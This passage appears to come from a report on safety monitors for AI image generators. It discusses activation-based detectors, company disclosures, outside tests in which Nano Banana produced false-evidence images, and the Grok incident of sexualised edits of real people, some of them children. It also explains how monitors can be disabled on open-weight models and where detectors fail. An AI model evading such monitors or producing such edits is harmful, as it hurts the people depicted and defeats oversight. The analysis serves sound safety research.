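Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) poses a further obstacle for internal monitors. InGuard's latent detector learned from pictures that the generator itself had made, but in most countries it is a crime even to possess CSAM, let alone produce it for training. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on material from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. A similar arrangement might let a developer pass existing images through a generator's network and record the activations, but a monitor trained this way might not work on pictures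 the model generates from scratch.

### Google and the open-weight developers

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers the generator better known as Nano Banana Pro and places it in a series of natively multimodal reasoning models. For the later Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes evaluations and adversarial testing done with internal safety teams, partly to improve the model. Such testing happens during development and may well make a generator safer, but describing it doesn't reveal which detectors run on each request.

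Outsiders can test a deployed generator's safeguards only by their results. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, written for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims. It produced images for all 30. With so few attempts, the true refusal rate for similar requests could be as high as about 10%. Ye and colleagues later got false evidence from Nano Banana 2 for 55.8% of plain requests, but they used different claims and wording, so the lower figure doesn't establish that Google had tightened its safeguards.

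Neither test shows why the pictures weren't blocked. A detector may have missed them, or Google's rules may have allowed them. The second explanation is quite plausible for false claims, because it is hard to prohibit them while making allowance for satire and fiction.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, leave much of the safeguarding to whoever runs the model. Black Forest Labs' licence for FLUX.1-dev requires users to filter content, but has no technical means of enforcing this on a private computer. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which inspects finished images, has little documentation. CompVis lists identifying unsafe images as the checker's direct use but leaves the developer and licence entries blank.

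### What silence about internal monitors means

OpenAI may use an internal monitor without disclosing it. Companies have reason to keep some safeguards secret, as Stable Diffusion's developers did with their list of forbidden concepts. OpenAI also refers to "broader offline and online monitoring" in the Images 2.5 card without describing all of it.

Still, the lack of any mention of internal monitors is some evidence, though weak, that they play no large part in these systems. OpenAI describes what each of its safety layers checks, and revealing that another layer reads activations would help an attacker little. Google's descriptions of its testing don't support a conclusion either way.

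The published error rates also don't show whether an internal monitor contributed to the result. They describe complete systems, and a blocked request looks the same to the user whichever layer blocked it. To show the monitor's contribution, a company would have to report the rates with and without it, as OpenAI did for the chat model's refusals in 2025.

### The sexualised edits made with Grok

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the results as public replies on X.

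X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act. Two days later, X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to subscribers too, and X added restrictions in places where such pictures are illegal.

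The first change affected who could make the pictures but not the rules about content. The second added a restriction on content. This sequence suggests that much of the failure was in policy, since the service had allowed a type of edit that it later banned.

Better nudity detection would not have solved this, because a picture of a woman in a bikini contains no nudity. The same picture is harmless if she posed for it. The harm came from editing a real person's photograph without consent, and activations don't show whether the person consented. The upload and the wording of the request were much better evidence, and both were available before generation began. OpenAI's rule on photographs of children, from the year before, applied at that stage.

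xAI's rules already forbade some of the pictures, such as sexualised images of children, so the lack of a rule doesn't explain them. A detector may have missed them, or xAI may not have applied one to these requests. The pictures that circulated are not enough to tell which happened, or to calculate an error rate, which would require the number of similar requests that Grok refused.

### Access to the running model

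A monitor needs software inside the generation process to read activations at the right layer and step. The company that runs a closed model can install this software. Outside auditors who work through the public service, such as Ye and colleagues and NewsGuard, get only a picture or a refusal, so they cannot build an internal monitor or check a company's claims about one.

An auditor could learn a good deal about a safety monitor without seeing the generator's parameters. The company could run the auditor's requests and return the monitor's scores with the pictures, including pictures it would normally have blocked. The auditor could then measure the monitor's false positive and false negative rates, and compare results for the same prompt across different seeds. The auditor would have to trust the company to return the real scores.

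Nearly all the published evidence on internal monitors comes from Stable Diffusion, FLUX and similar generators, because their open weights give researchers all the access they need. But anyone who runs such a model can also turn off the monitor, so a monitor on a private computer mostly protects users who themselves want to avoid harmful pictures.

Many people use open-weight generators through websites, where the operator can install a published monitor that users can't remove. These websites are probably the easiest place to try internal monitoring in practice, because their operators can access the activations and receive real requests.

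### Generators without denoising steps

Most of the published monitors assume a diffusion model, and some of the most widely used generators may not be one. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, in contrast to the diffusion model DALL·E. An autoregressive generator produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Each token $x_i$ depends on the prompt $c$ and the tokens before it:

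$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N\mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,c) .$$

A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. OpenAI hasn't fully described its design, but one of the sample pictures it released with the model shows a whiteboard with the suggestion to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". If that decoder were a diffusion model, it would have denoising steps to monitor, but by then the tokens might already have determined most of the picture. The Images 2.5 card doesn't state which architecture the newer models use.

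A purely autoregressive generator has no predicted noise for In-Generation Detection to use and no one-step estimate of the whole picture for InGuard's latent detector. The content of an unfinished picture depends on the order in which the tokens are generated. Suppose a generator fills in a picture of 1,024 tokens row by row from the top. After 512 tokens, the upper half is essentially complete and the lower half doesn't exist, so a detector could recognise a face in the upper half but would miss a wound near the bottom. The Infinity models, which Kumar and colleagues used in their erasure experiments, instead refine the whole picture from coarse to fine, so an early version would show the entire scene in rough form.

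In either case, linear probes and sparse autoencoders can be trained on the network's activations. Probes might even work before the image is finished, if the network represents the lower half of a scene before drawing it. But a low score halfway through could also mean the content of the lower half is not yet determined. A probe could also easily be detecting the user's words rather than the image's content, because in a model like GPT-4o the same network may process the conversation and produce the image tokens. Comparing the probe's scores across pictures generated from the same prompt would reveal this, as it would in a diffusion model.
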